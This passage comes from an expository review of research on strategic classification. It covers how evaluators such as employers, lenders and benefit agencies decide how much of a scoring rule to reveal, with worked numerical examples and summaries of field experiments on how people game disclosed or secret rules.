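These are worst-case results, in which an adversary chooses who applies and in what order, so an ordinary evaluator may do much better. They also assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly if people knew it, and that people know every past rule exactly. The second assumption is realistic for published admission cutoffs but not for automated résumé screening.

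An evaluator could instead try to stay unpredictable by drawing its rule at random for each person. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026), which builds on work by Ahmadi and colleagues (2023), compares two versions of this idea. In one, people know the odds but not which rule was drawn, and in the other, the evaluator tells each person the drawn rule before she responds. When the evaluator hides the draw, the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of people it judges. When it reveals the draw, that number need grow only with the square root of the number of people, so judging four times as many people only doubles the extra mistakes.

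Ederer and colleagues seem to find the opposite because their model assumes that workers dislike risk and find every hour of effort a burden. In Hutton and colleagues' model, any change within a person's reach takes no effort or money, so she loses nothing by switching to whichever features give her the best odds. Uncertainty is more likely to discourage gaming when a person has a lot to lose from a failed attempt, as with a bribe or a forged certificate, than when the attempt takes a minute, as with pasting keywords into a résumé.

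## How much of the rule should an evaluator reveal?

An evaluator can reveal part of its rule. A technology firm can tell candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees (two standard ways of organising data), and a lender can say that it ignores collateral. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* gives both examples and studies which partial disclosures would help an evaluator judge people accurately. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose what to reveal, which differ mainly in what they assume people already believe.

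### Ruling out some of the possible rules

In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, everyone starts with the same prior, which is a list of rules the evaluator might be using and a probability for each. The evaluator has already fixed its real rule, and can announce a shorter list that still includes it. People then drop the rules left off, scale up the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and make whichever change gives them the highest chance of acceptance minus the cost of the change.

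An invented example shows why an evaluator might not publish its cutoff. An employer wants applicants who would score at least 60 unaided, and its real cutoff is 72. The job is worth 250 to each applicant, and every extra point costs a flat 10, unlike in the earlier worked example. An applicant who is sure of the cutoff therefore gains by closing a gap of up to 24 points. There are 100 applicants at each whole score from 1 to 100, and they all think the cutoff is equally likely to be 60, 72 or 100.

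| What the employer says | Cutoffs still possible | Lowest starting score that gets in | Applicants misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60, 72, 100 | 64 | 400 qualified people refused |
| "It isn't 60" | 72, 100 | 60 | None |
| "It isn't 100" | 60, 72 | 48 | 1,200 unqualified people accepted |
| "It is 72" | 72 | 48 | 1,200 unqualified people accepted |

If the employer says nothing, an applicant who starts at 60 thinks she already has a one-in-three chance of the job. Reaching 72 would add another third, worth about 83, but would cost 120, so she stays at 60 and the employer refuses her. Once the employer rules out 60 as the cutoff, reaching 72 gives her an even chance, worth 125, and she makes the effort. An applicant at 59 would have to spend 130, more than the chance is worth, so she doesn't try.

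The employer has to rule out the right alternative. If it rules out a cutoff of 100, a score of 72 guarantees the job, and applicants scoring as low as 48 make the effort to reach it, just as they would if the employer had published the cutoff.

The employer could also get perfect accuracy by raising the cutoff to 84 and publishing it. Qualified applicants would then spend an average of 73 each, compared with 38 when the employer keeps the cutoff at 72 and says only that it isn't 60. Half of that 38 is wasted, because applicants who start between 88 and 99 raise their scores to 100 in case that is the cutoff.

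Sometimes the employer can't raise the cutoff far enough to offset gaming. In one of the paper's examples, scores run from 0 to 2, people are qualified from 1.9, and anyone will move up to one full point for certain acceptance. The best cutoff to publish is 2, and it judges only 55% of people correctly. Suppose instead that the cutoff is 2 but people think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Moving from 1.8 to 2 would raise their chance of acceptance by only 10 percentage points, and they will move at most 0.1 points for that. No unqualified person therefore moves to 2, while everyone who starts above 1.9 does. The employer can judge everyone correctly by revealing nothing, because people already put most of the weight on a cutoff that is too low.

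An employer can also announce a range for the cutoff. Suppose applicants think that every cutoff within some wide range is equally likely, and the employer truthfully tells them that it lies between 64 and 84. Each extra point inside that range raises the chance of getting in by five percentage points, which is worth 12.50 and costs 10. Any applicant who finds it worthwhile to add points therefore goes all the way to 84, as they would if the employer had published a cutoff of 84. If the range were 50 points wide, each point would be worth only 5, less than it costs, so nobody would add any. The employer would then refuse all the qualified applicants who start below 72.

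The best disclosure also depends on which mistakes the evaluator most wants to avoid. The paper proves that, when people differ on a single score and the cutoff is at or above the true standard, the evaluator rejects at least as many qualified people under any partial disclosure as under full publication. This is because an applicant who wouldn't make the effort to reach a cutoff she is sure of won't make it for one she is unsure of. If the evaluator cares only about keeping unqualified people out, disclosing nothing is never worse than publishing the rule, though partial disclosure can sometimes be better than both.

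The evaluator and the applicants may both struggle with the calculations this requires. For an arbitrary prior, choosing the best list to announce is NP-hard, though there is a fast method for cases where all the candidate rules are equally likely. Applicants can have an even harder problem, because each combination of rules is a possible target, and 20 possible rules give over a million combinations.

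Applicants in the model also don't ask why the employer ruled out 60 but left 100 on the list. An applicant who realised that the employer gains when applicants fear a cutoff of 100 would take that possibility less seriously, and the announcement would then have much the same effect as publishing 72.

### Satisfying every possible rule

An evaluator may not know what probabilities people assign to its possible rules. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) therefore leaves probabilities out. The evaluator publishes a set of rules and promises to use one of them, and people plan for the worst case. They change their features only if they would then be accepted under every rule in the set and acceptance is worth the change. In one example, a firm announces that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, and candidates who want to be safe must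 prepare for both.

Hikri and Rosenfeld call the combinations of features that every rule in the set accepts the area of positivity. Suppose the employer from the worked example really uses 0.8 × résumé + 0.2 × letter ≥ 60, but tells applicants that the two weights may be the other way round. The area of positivity then contains the pairs of marks that reach 60 both ways. With squared costs again, and a job worth 250, applicants respond like this:

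| Starting marks (résumé, letter) | Cost of passing the real rule | Cost of passing both rules | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (58, 58) | 6 | 8 | Raises both to 60 | Accepted |
| (58, 30) | 85 | 876 | Nothing | Refused |
| (75, 50) | 0 | 37 | Works mainly on her letter | Accepted, but the work was unnecessary |
| (80, 20) | 0 | 1,153 | Nothing | Accepted |

The extra rule keeps out the applicant at (58, 30), who would have got in if she had known the weights. That helps the employer only if such lopsided applicants tend to be unqualified.

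Adding a rule to the set can remove combinations from the area of positivity but can't add any, so the nearest combination in the area never gets closer. Hikri and Rosenfeld measure social burden as the average cost to qualified people of reaching the area, so adding possible rules around the same real rule never lowers the burden. This measure counts the cost of being certain of acceptance, which can be far more than people actually spend. If the applicant at (80, 20) is qualified, she adds 1,153 to the total even though she gets in without doing anything. The burden can fall if an evaluator that is allowed to publish a larger set also chooses a different real rule.

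Being vague about the cutoff alone achieves little. If the employer publishes the weights and says only that the cutoff is between 60 and 73, everyone plans for 73, and the result is the same as publishing 73. Being vague about the weights can have effects that published linear rules cannot. With a published linear rule, the evaluator can shift the line between accepted and refused applicants, but the line stays straight, and the evaluator's best possible accuracy after people respond is the same as if nobody had responded.

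A straight-line rule does badly if, for example, the qualified applicants are those with an outstanding résumé and those who are solid on both documents. The employer can instead make its real rule accept only outstanding résumés, and publish it alongside other possible rules. If it chooses the other rules well, only the applicants who are solid on both documents will find it worthwhile to reach the area of positivity. Doing so gets them past the real rule, so the employer accepts both kinds of qualified applicant and few others.

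Hikri and Rosenfeld simulated a population of this sort. A rule trained as if nobody would respond was 62.9% accurate once people did respond, and the best published rule that allowed for their responses reached 88.4%. A set of two possible rules gave 94.5% accuracy, and a set of three gave 99.2%. The real rule in the set of three was the same line as the rule trained as if nobody would respond, so the whole gain over that rule came from the two extra rules, which controlled who found it worthwhile to change their features. In a second simulation, with up to seven rules in the set, accuracy generally rose as the evaluator added rules, while the social burden fell at first and then rose moderately.

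The third test used census data on people in Alabama to predict who has a job. The evaluator published a range for each weight, and the researchers limited how wide the ranges could be. When the limit was tight, their method did no better than learning a rule for full publication and then adding the widest permitted ranges. With looser limits, their method improved and then levelled off without using the full width allowed, while the accuracy of the alternative fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. An employer that has designed its rule for full publication could therefore do badly by blurring it later. The researchers simulated people's responses in all three tests, so the tests can't show whether real applicants plan for the worst case.

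Hikri and Rosenfeld also give a regulator a role, because a set of rules that includes the real one can still be useless. An evaluator free to choose any set could publish its real rule together with its exact opposite. No features would satisfy both, so nobody would change theirs. A regulator could limit the number of rules in the set or the width of the ranges, or require all the rules to resemble the real one.

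### What happens when applicants compare results

If the evaluator keeps using one fixed rule, applicants can narrow down what it could be by sharing their results, as the YouTubers who compared their view counts tried to do. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, tested how long partial disclosure keeps working when people share results. Simulated people responded to a classifier one after another and reported the outcome, and 5% of the reports were wrong. On credit card fraud data, a hidden or partly disclosed fixed rule initially did at least as well as the alternative Geary and Gouk propose, but it was doing worse within 100 reports.

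Geary and Gouk propose instead that the evaluator publish two rules and pick one at random for each person. If the employer tosses a coin between the résumé-heavy rule and the letter-heavy one, the applicant at (58, 30) can satisfy only one of them, so she gets in half the time however many results she studies. On the fraud data and two other datasets, the best random pair was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single published rule. Geary and Gouk measured these gains at the level of gaming effort where the difference was largest. The gain disappeared when gaming was very easy or very hard, which is consistent with Hutton and colleagues' finding that randomness protects an evaluator poorly when changes take no effort. A random draw also means that two identical applicants can get different answers.

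### Recommending an action

An evaluator can tell each person what to do instead of describing its rule. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris et al., 2021) studies a bank that keeps its rule secret but recommends an action to each applicant. The bank commits in advance to a public policy for choosing its recommendations. Applicants share a prior over the possible rules, and each uses the policy to infer what her recommendation implies about the real one. The policy must be incentive-compatible, meaning that each applicant expects to do at least as well by following her recommendation as by doing anything else.

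In the paper's example, an applicant to a bank can pay off some debt or do nothing. Under some possible cutoffs, paying gets her approved when she would otherwise be refused, and under the others it doesn't affect the decision. The bank wants her to pay whatever the cutoff, because it prefers customers with less debt.

Let $m$ be the probability, under the shared prior, that paying makes the difference. Say approval is worth $V$ and paying costs $k$. The bank always recommends paying when it makes the difference, and otherwise recommends it with probability $q$. An applicant who gets the recommendation then reckons that the chance it will make the difference is

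$$\frac{m}{m + q(1-m)}$$

She follows the advice if this chance times $V$ is at least $k$. Solving for $q$ gives the most often the bank can recommend a pointless payment without losing her trust:

$$q = \frac{m\,(V-k)}{k\,(1-m)}$$

or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

Suppose approval is worth 250, paying costs 100, and $m$ is 0.3. If the bank reveals nothing, paying has an expected benefit of 75, so nobody pays. If it reveals its rule, the 30% who benefit will pay. With the best recommendation policy, $q$ is about 0.64 and 75% of applicants pay.

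Harris and colleagues prove that the best policy leaves neither side worse off on average than giving no information. In this example, though, the bank gets the whole gain. Out of 100 applicants, 75 spend 100 each, and 30 of them get an approval worth 250 that they would otherwise have missed, so the applicants' total cost and total benefit are both 7,500. Full disclosure would have left them with a gain of 45 each. These figures leave out any benefit of paying off debt beyond getting the loan, which could be large.

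If paying costs 5.01 and changes the outcome for only 2% of applicants, then 2% pay when the bank fully discloses its rule, nobody pays when it discloses nothing, and more than 99% pay when it makes recommendations.

Harris and colleagues also simulated recommendations using the records of 9,282 customers with home equity lines of credit. The best policy did at least as well for the lender as full disclosure or silence in every case they tried, and it did clearly better on average.

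An applicant must know the policy and believe that the bank sticks to it, although she can learn almost nothing from her own recommendation about how often the bank gives pointless ones. The model also assumes that each recommendation is private. If applicants compared theirs, they might be able to reconstruct the rule. Unlike the lists of changes that Ustun and colleagues propose, the bank's advice includes some payments that the bank knows can't affect the decision.

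### Effects on groups

Partial disclosure can affect groups differently, even when everyone gets the same information. In the model of Avasarala and colleagues, the group that can change its features more easily loses its advantage when people treat a moderately inaccurate announcement of the weights as accurate. An evaluator that wanted equal outcomes would therefore choose an intermediate level of transparency.

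This equality leaves both groups worse off than full disclosure does. By the paper's formula, the average net gain under full disclosure in the earlier example is 0.375 for the group with easier changes and 0.167 for the other. When the errors are large enough to equalise the groups, both gain only 0.034. The disadvantaged group loses about four-fifths of its gain, and the other group loses even more. With larger errors, both groups would do better to change nothing.

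People who weigh new information against what they already believe, whom Avasarala and colleagues call Bayesian agents, behave differently. When such a person estimates the rule, she gives the announced weights a share $\gamma^2/(\gamma^2+\sigma^2)$ and her prior the rest, where $\gamma$ measures how unsure she was beforehand and $\sigma$ is the typical error in the announcement. She largely ignores a very vague announcement, so the gap between groups can't grow without limit.

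The gap in net gain between the two groups can still shrink and then grow again as the announcement gets vaguer. Suppose both groups start with beliefs that are right on average but quite uncertain ($\gamma = 1$). In the same example, the gap is 0.21 under full disclosure, falls to 0.09 when the announcement's typical error is 1, and returns to 0.21 as the errors become so large that everyone ignores the announcement. When people are more confident in prior beliefs that are somewhat wrong, the gap only shrinks as the announcement gets vaguer.

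The groups may also start out knowing about different numbers of features. Clearer disclosure narrows the gap in scores if the disadvantaged group knows about fewer features than the other. If the disadvantaged group knows about more, disclosure widens the gap by removing that advantage.

A related proposal concerns rules meant to be fair between groups. An evaluator might require equal acceptance rates for men and women (demographic parity) and set separate thresholds to achieve it. Earlier research found that if people know about such a condition, those in the advantaged group can sometimes exploit it and make the gap between groups larger than it would be with no condition. But Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Partial Fairness Awareness* that hiding the condition leads qualified people to aim for the wrong threshold, so the evaluator refuses more of them.

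One proposal is to publish a list of fairness conditions that the evaluator might be using, including the option of no condition, and hide which one is real. People start out believing that each option is equally likely, apply repeatedly, and update their beliefs after each decision. In simulations on four datasets covering credit, income, diabetes and mobile payments, the gap between groups was smaller than when the evaluator published its condition, and the evaluator accepted at least as many qualified people in most comparisons.

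Lv and colleagues also prove that people's beliefs converge on the real condition. This helps qualified applicants, but it should gradually recreate the situation that secrecy was meant to prevent. Their figures show some of this. With slow learners, the gap in acceptance rates rose from 0.170 after 5 rounds to 0.188 after 40, while the measure of qualified people accepted rose from 0.545 to 0.573. Faster learners had larger gaps and higher acceptance at every stage. Few people apply 40 times to an evaluator whose rule never changes, so a real applicant might neither be protected by the secrecy nor learn the rule.

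### Beliefs that fit neither model

People report widely differing folk theories that rarely include weights, so job seekers don't share a common prior. Applicants don't generally plan for the worst case either. Someone who hides keywords in a résumé, for example, is betting that the software will reward the keywords and that nobody will notice them.

Even small differences in applicants' beliefs can change the result. In the invented case with three possible cutoffs, the employer got every decision right by saying that the cutoff wasn't 60, because applicants then thought 72 and 100 equally likely. If they instead think 72 has a 60% chance, the employer hires 200 unqualified people. If they give it a 40% chance, the employer rejects 300 qualified people. And if they never believed that anyone would set a cutoff of 100, the announcement reveals the real cutoff, and the employer hires 1,200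 unqualified people. The worst-case model is just as sensitive. If the applicant at (58, 30) thinks the two sets of weights are equally likely, she will pay 85 for a half chance of a job worth 250, and she will get the job.

The better an evaluator understands people's beliefs, the more easily it can use those beliefs for its own ends. The employer that rules out a cutoff of 60 says nothing false, but its success depends on good applicants worrying about a cutoff of 100 that it never intended to use. Requiring evaluators to tell the truth wouldn't prevent this. In the simulations by Harris and colleagues, the lender gained most from its recommendations when borrowers were least certain about its rule, so a lender that could influence how certain borrowers were would have a reason to keep them uncertain.

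## Does disclosure reduce manipulation or redirect it?

Theories of partial disclosure have to assume how people will respond to what they learn. A few studies have measured the response, and their results seem to conflict. An explanation made job interviewees more honest, but a published formula made phone users in Kenya better at appearing to be high earners.

Part of the conflict disappears if we separate the effort people put into gaming from the error it causes. Someone who learns the rule may put in the same effort as before but shift it from features that don't count to features that do, which can increase the evaluator's error.

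Goergen and colleagues found that people can start gaming an evaluation when they are told only that an AI will judge them. The studies below all involve fuller disclosure.

### Explaining how the AI judges

Explaining how an AI will judge interviewees might calm those who are nervous about an unknown judge, or it might show them what to fake. *From Opacity to Transparency* calls this a transparency paradox and reports eight studies of it. An unexplained AI made interviewees more stressed and more deceptive than a human evaluator did, and explaining how it would judge them brought their stress and deception back to roughly the human level.

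Manipulation therefore fell, but only to the level seen with human interviewers, for whom people also embellish. The explanation seems to have removed the extra embellishment that came from not knowing what the AI assessed. Some effort may also have shifted to behaviour the researchers didn't measure. The interview software scored facial expressions, so an applicant who understood that might invent fewer accomplishments and smile more, and a measure of deception wouldn't detect the smiling.

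The employer gained less than the applicants did. The second main experiment compared human evaluators working alone, human evaluators who also saw the AI's scores, and the AI alone. Evaluators who saw the scores stayed close to them and discounted their own judgement, although the scores didn't distinguish honest interviewees from deceptive ones. An employer could therefore explain its system, get more honest interviews, and still fail to reward the honest applicants. If applicants learned that honesty went unrewarded, the explanation might stop working.

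### Showing people the weights

Ebrahimi and colleagues went further and showed people every weight in a bar chart. They asked 100 Americans to advise a relative applying to college, where an AI system would predict the chance of admission. Each participant divided ten hours of work among the features. Some had two features, a résumé and a cover letter, and others also had an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The weights were either similar or clearly unequal.

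Each hour of work raised a feature's mark by 5 points for the first four hours, by 2.5 for the next four, and by 1 after that. If the résumé counts more than twice as much as the letter, the eighth hour spent on the résumé adds more to the overall score than the first hour spent on the letter. The best plan with two unequal features was therefore to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the letter.

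| Features and weights | Best plan | Everything on one feature | Another plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, similar | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four, similar | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two, unequal | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four, unequal | 1 | 1 | 22 |

The fall from 21 people to 1 is partly due to how the researchers designed the task. When the weights were similar, many plans were equally good. With two features, for example, any plan that gave neither feature more than six hours counted as correct. Unequal weights left little room for error.

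Even so, participants repeatedly spread their time too evenly. When the four features had unequal weights, participants on average gave the most important one about four hours too few. Eighteen of the 24 spent time on the LinkedIn profile, which should have received none. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that people either overestimated its weight or disliked leaving any feature untouched. Some participants with equal weights instead spent extra time on the résumé, apparently because it started with the lower mark.

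The effect of these mistakes depends on the number of features. With two weights of 0.7 and 0.3, someone who divided her hours as the average participant did would gain about 3% fewer points than with the best plan. With four invented weights of 0.55, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05, she would gain about 16% fewer.

The study can't show whether disclosure reduced manipulation, because every participant saw the weights and had exactly ten hours to spend. It does show that people who have seen the true rule can still act on a different one. Participants had little reason to work out the best plan, since the relative was imaginary and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

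### Publishing the exact formula

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) directly compared secret and published rules among 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. It imitated the digital credit services common in Kenya, which use data on a borrower's calls, texts and other phone use to decide how much to lend. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid participants each week according to what it predicted about them, such as their income.

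The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to fake. In some weeks, participants could do as they liked, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered to pay a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call received.

If changing a behaviour by $d$ units takes effort worth $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$, a person who earns $\beta$ for each unit will change it by $\beta/c$. The value of $c$ can therefore be inferred from the size of her response to a known $\beta$. The table uses estimates of $c$ for five behaviours.

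| Behaviour | Weekly increase if each one earns a cent | Effort needed for ten more |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 | 1.8 cents |
| Texts received | 27 | 1.9 cents |
| Calls made | 2.1 | 24 cents |
| Calls received | 0.9 | 56 cents |
| Different people who send a text | 0.2 | $3 |

Texts were very easy to fake, and received texts were almost as easy to fake as sent ones. Averages and measures of variability were much harder to change. The average length of a call, for instance, barely changed in response to payment.

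Paying for one behaviour could also change another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to ring them. If an evaluator used both features, rewarding missed calls would shift the text count too. Most such side effects were too small to detect.

People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th percentile.

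The researchers built two kinds of rule, each using at most three behaviours so it would fit on a small screen. The standard rule gave the best prediction from natural behaviour. For income, it paid 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because people with higher incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts.

The strategy-robust rule gave the best prediction after people had responded to it. Its weights solve

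$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-\alpha-\beta\cdot x^*(\beta)\big)^2\Big],\qquad x^*_k(\beta)=x_k+\gamma\,\frac{\beta_k}{c_k}$$

where $y$ is the payment the person should get, $\alpha$ is a base payment, $x_k$ is her natural level of behaviour $k$, and $\gamma$ is her gaming ability. For income, this rule cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107 cents and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to fake. It kept most of the weight on calls.

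In the last part of the experiment, from November 2019 to January 2020, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. Some people were told only the characteristic and the reward. Others also saw the formula and a slider calculator that showed what they would earn for different amounts of each behaviour. The app gave rates in whole shillings, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls, because focus groups had struggled with decimals. After people had seen the formula for a characteristic, the app did not offer them a reward for the same characteristic with the formula hidden.

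### What people did with the formula

The income challenge shows how behaviour changed, compared with weeks in which the app offered no reward for changing it.

| | Calls made | Texts sent | Texts received |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the standard rule paid (cents each) | +0.625 | −0.395 | +0.065 |
| Change when the rule was secret | −4.7 | +12.5 | +17.4 |
| Change when people saw the formula | +13.7 | −17.5 | −6.5 |

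People changed their calls and texts by similar amounts, about 35 under secrecy and 38 under disclosure, but in opposite directions. Those who had to guess the rule sent more texts, which it penalised. At the rule's prices, their changes would have lost them about 7 cents, while those who saw the formula would have gained about 15. Only around 80 people took part in each version, so chance could explain any one of these figures.

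The pattern held across all eight characteristics in the experiment. When the rule was secret, 38.5% of the measured changes went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when people saw the formula. Under secrecy, 21.1% of the changes were statistically significant and in the wrong direction, which is more than chance would explain.

Some of that movement in the wrong direction may not come from guessing. The researchers measured change against weeks that mostly came earlier in the study, so any general shift in phone use around Christmas would look like a response to the rule. But such a shift would affect both groups, so the difference between them is more reliable than either group's figure alone.

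Disclosure made the standard rule's predictions clearly worse. The table gives the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over all eight characteristics.

| Rule | No reward for gaming | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. If the evaluator had switched to the strategy-robust rule when it disclosed, its error would have been only 9.3% higher than with the secret standard rule. The strategy-robust rule's own error was about 11% higher when disclosed than when secret.

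*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports these losses as 17% and 6%. The higher figures match the errors in the appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) to the published version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

The 23% figure may be high for a typical rule. The researchers chose the characteristics partly because the two kinds of rule differed most on them, and they acknowledge that this favours rules that are sensitive to gaming. For income alone, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by less than 4%. The rules were also weak to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in people's income.

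Another reason for caution is that many participants had already practised, because the app had earlier paid them for one of the behaviours in the rule they later faced. In the appendix, Björkegren and colleagues report the results without these people. Errors under disclosure barely changed, at $4.68 for the standard rule and $4.11 for the strategy-robust one, but errors under secrecy rose to $5.12 and $4.41. Disclosure therefore does not seem to have increased errors among the remaining participants. The secrecy figures are imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45 for the standard rule, so they don't overturn the main result, but they do make the 23% estimate of the loss less certain.

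### When officials learn the formula

The Kenyan app paid a little more for each additional call, so there was no score at which it made sense to stop. Many evaluators instead use a cutoff, and someone who knows both the formula and the cutoff can work out exactly how much to change to reach it.

Colombia used a formula to score how poor households were, and those below a threshold qualified for social programmes. Camacho and Conover (2011) found that households began to bunch just below the threshold after local officials learned the formula. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites their estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. It also repeats their anecdotes of people who moved or hid their possessions, or who borrowed and lent children.

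This is the clearest case of disclosure increasing manipulation, although the officials, unlike the participants in Kenya, were not randomly assigned to receive the formula. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) found similar manipulation at the pass marks of New York's school exams, where teachers could raise a student's score. In both cases, the people who knew the rule also helped to produce the data. Giving a formula to households that have to change their own circumstances might have a much smaller effect than giving it to officials who can change what goes on the form.

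A question on a form can also disclose a criterion. In Indonesia, the government added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census that people could expect to affect their benefits. Denying that you own a television is much easier than getting rid of it, and people then underreported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, according to Banerjee and colleagues (2018).

### Cheap features and wrong guesses

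The Kenyan cost estimates can show why disclosure sometimes reduces effort and sometimes increases it. Suppose a person believes that each unit of behaviour $k$ earns her $\hat\beta_k$, while the rule really pays $\beta_k$. She changes the behaviour by $\hat\beta_k/c_k$, so her total effort and the change in her payment are

$$\text{effort}=\sum_k\frac{\hat\beta_k^2}{2c_k},\qquad \text{change in payment}=\sum_k\frac{\beta_k\hat\beta_k}{c_k}$$

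A participant's effort depends only on what she believes, but her payment also depends on whether she is right. Suppose an invented participant guesses that the app will pay 0.3 cents for every text she sends and every call she makes, because high earners seem to be busy people. With the costs from the experiment, a person of average gaming ability would respond as follows. In the last two rows, each rule also includes the third behaviour.

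| Income rule | Texts sent | Calls made | Effort | Change in payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, secret | +8.6 | +0.6 | 1.4 cents | −3.0 cents |
| Standard, disclosed | −11.3 | +1.3 | 2.7 cents | +5.4 cents |
| Strategy-robust, disclosed | −3.1 | +1.1 | 0.6 cents | +1.2 cents |

Disclosing the standard rule nearly doubles the evaluated person's effort and turns a loss into a gain. Disclosing the strategy-robust rule cuts her effort by more than half, because she had expected a good reward for something very easy to fake and learns that there isn't one.

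A secret rule can produce more gaming than a published one if people overestimate what they can gain from easy changes. Interviewees facing an unexplained AI may have made this mistake, since many seem to have embellished everything in case it counted. Disclosure will increase people's effort if they underestimate the rewards or don't suspect that a feature counts.

Uncertainty alone does little to discourage gaming in this model. Björkegren and colleagues note that risk-neutral people respond to the average of the rules they consider possible, so a vague rule discourages them only if their average guess is low. Risk-averse people hold back more, as in Ederer and colleagues' model.

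More gaming effort doesn't always mean more error. If everyone had the same gaming ability, disclosing the standard rule would raise everyone's payment by 5.4 cents, and cutting the base payment by the same amount would remove the error. The effort would be wasted, but the predictions would be as good as before. But some people gain much more than others from the same rule, and the evaluator can't tell the extra gain from a real difference in income.

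Gaming can even improve predictions if it is easier for the people the evaluator is looking for. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found their phone behaviour about 9% easier to change, so a rule meant to identify people with technical skills might work slightly better if everyone can try to game it.

### Rules built for disclosure

Every behaviour in the Kenyan rules was a proxy. Sending fewer texts doesn't raise anyone's income, so all the changes were gaming. The researchers' model leaves out features that affect the outcome. If a published rule rewards such features, people's efforts to meet it can improve the outcome, although Björkegren and colleagues note that a rule restricted to these features may predict less well.

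*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* doesn't show how much a lender would lose by publishing a rule that rewards paying on time. The Sallie Mae emails reduced late payments but didn't give borrowers a formula.

*Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, which builds on work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, shows that if any reasonable rule can lead people to put their effort into a chosen kind of improvement, a linear rule can too. Linear rules are also the easiest to publish. But the participants who saw linear weights on a bar chart mostly chose the wrong plan, so the way an evaluator presents its rule probably also matters. The Kenyan app told people what they would earn for each action and let them try different amounts, and most of their changes then went in the right direction. No study has compared the two presentations.

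An evaluator can also allow for gaming before it publishes anything. In Kenya, this added very little error. With no reward for gaming, the strategy-robust rule's error was 8 cents higher than the standard rule's. When both rules were secret, the strategy-robust rule did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. The evaluator could also have predicted how much disclosure would raise the error. From the measured costs alone, the researchers' model predicted that replacing a secret standard rule with a published strategy-robust one would raise the error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they found.

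The model was much less accurate about the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 under disclosure instead of $4.64. It is therefore better at identifying rules that are hard to game than at estimating the damage to rules that are easy to game.

Dropping every feature that people can fake is a poor substitute for the strategy-robust method, which can keep those features with smaller weights. In simulations with the Kenyan data, leaving out the most manipulable behaviours sometimes made predictions worse, because those behaviours still contained useful information.

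Few employers or lenders will pay thousands of people to change their behaviour for weeks before choosing a rule. Björkegren and colleagues therefore tested a cheaper method, asking 171 people to predict how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for a given reward. Thirteen were experts in fields such as development economics or machine learning, and the rest were online workers. The respondents barely distinguished between behaviours. Their predictions implied costs between 3.8 and 5.9 for all seven behaviours in the income and intelligence rules, whereas the costs from the experiment ranged from 0.035 to 3.5.

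Even these poor guesses helped with one of the two rules. In a simulation of the published income rule, the error was $3.88 for the standard version, $3.64 for the version built on the survey's guesses, and $3.59 for the version built on the measured costs. For the intelligence rule, the guesses made no difference, and even the measured costs hardly helped.

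## Is the risk of gaming a good reason to keep the rule secret?

Publishing the exact formula made the Kenyan app's predictions worse, and many organisations give that risk as their reason for revealing nothing. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) collects examples. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns to decide which ones to audit, and it keeps both the formula and each person's score secret. Credit bureaus say that borrowers who knew the formula could hide risky behaviour. Cofone and Strandburg, both law professors, think organisations use this argument far more often than the facts justify.

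### When can people game a disclosed rule?

They argue that disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only if four conditions hold together:

1. The rule relies on weak proxies, meaning features that are only loosely tied to the quality that matters.
2. The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
3. Changing those features is worth the cost, both singly and in whatever combination would alter the decision.
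4. The change raises the score without making the person more deserving of a good outcome.

The answers differ from feature to feature, even within one credit score or one résumé screen.

| Feature | Weak proxy? | Changeable? | Worth the cost? | Score rises without improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: paying bills on time | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credit: length of credit history | Partly | Only by waiting | Rarely | Partly |
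| Credit: number of accounts | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Résumé: words from the advertisement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Résumé: a relevant degree | Partly | Over several years | Rarely, for one job | Usually not |

Only the number of accounts and the advertisement's words clearly meet all four conditions. A lender can safely reveal that late payments count, and Cofone and Strandburg call this kind of disclosure "a tutorial in good financial behaviour". They also report that Canadian banks publish how they assess mortgage risk without any visible gaming, because income, employment and savings are hard to fake.

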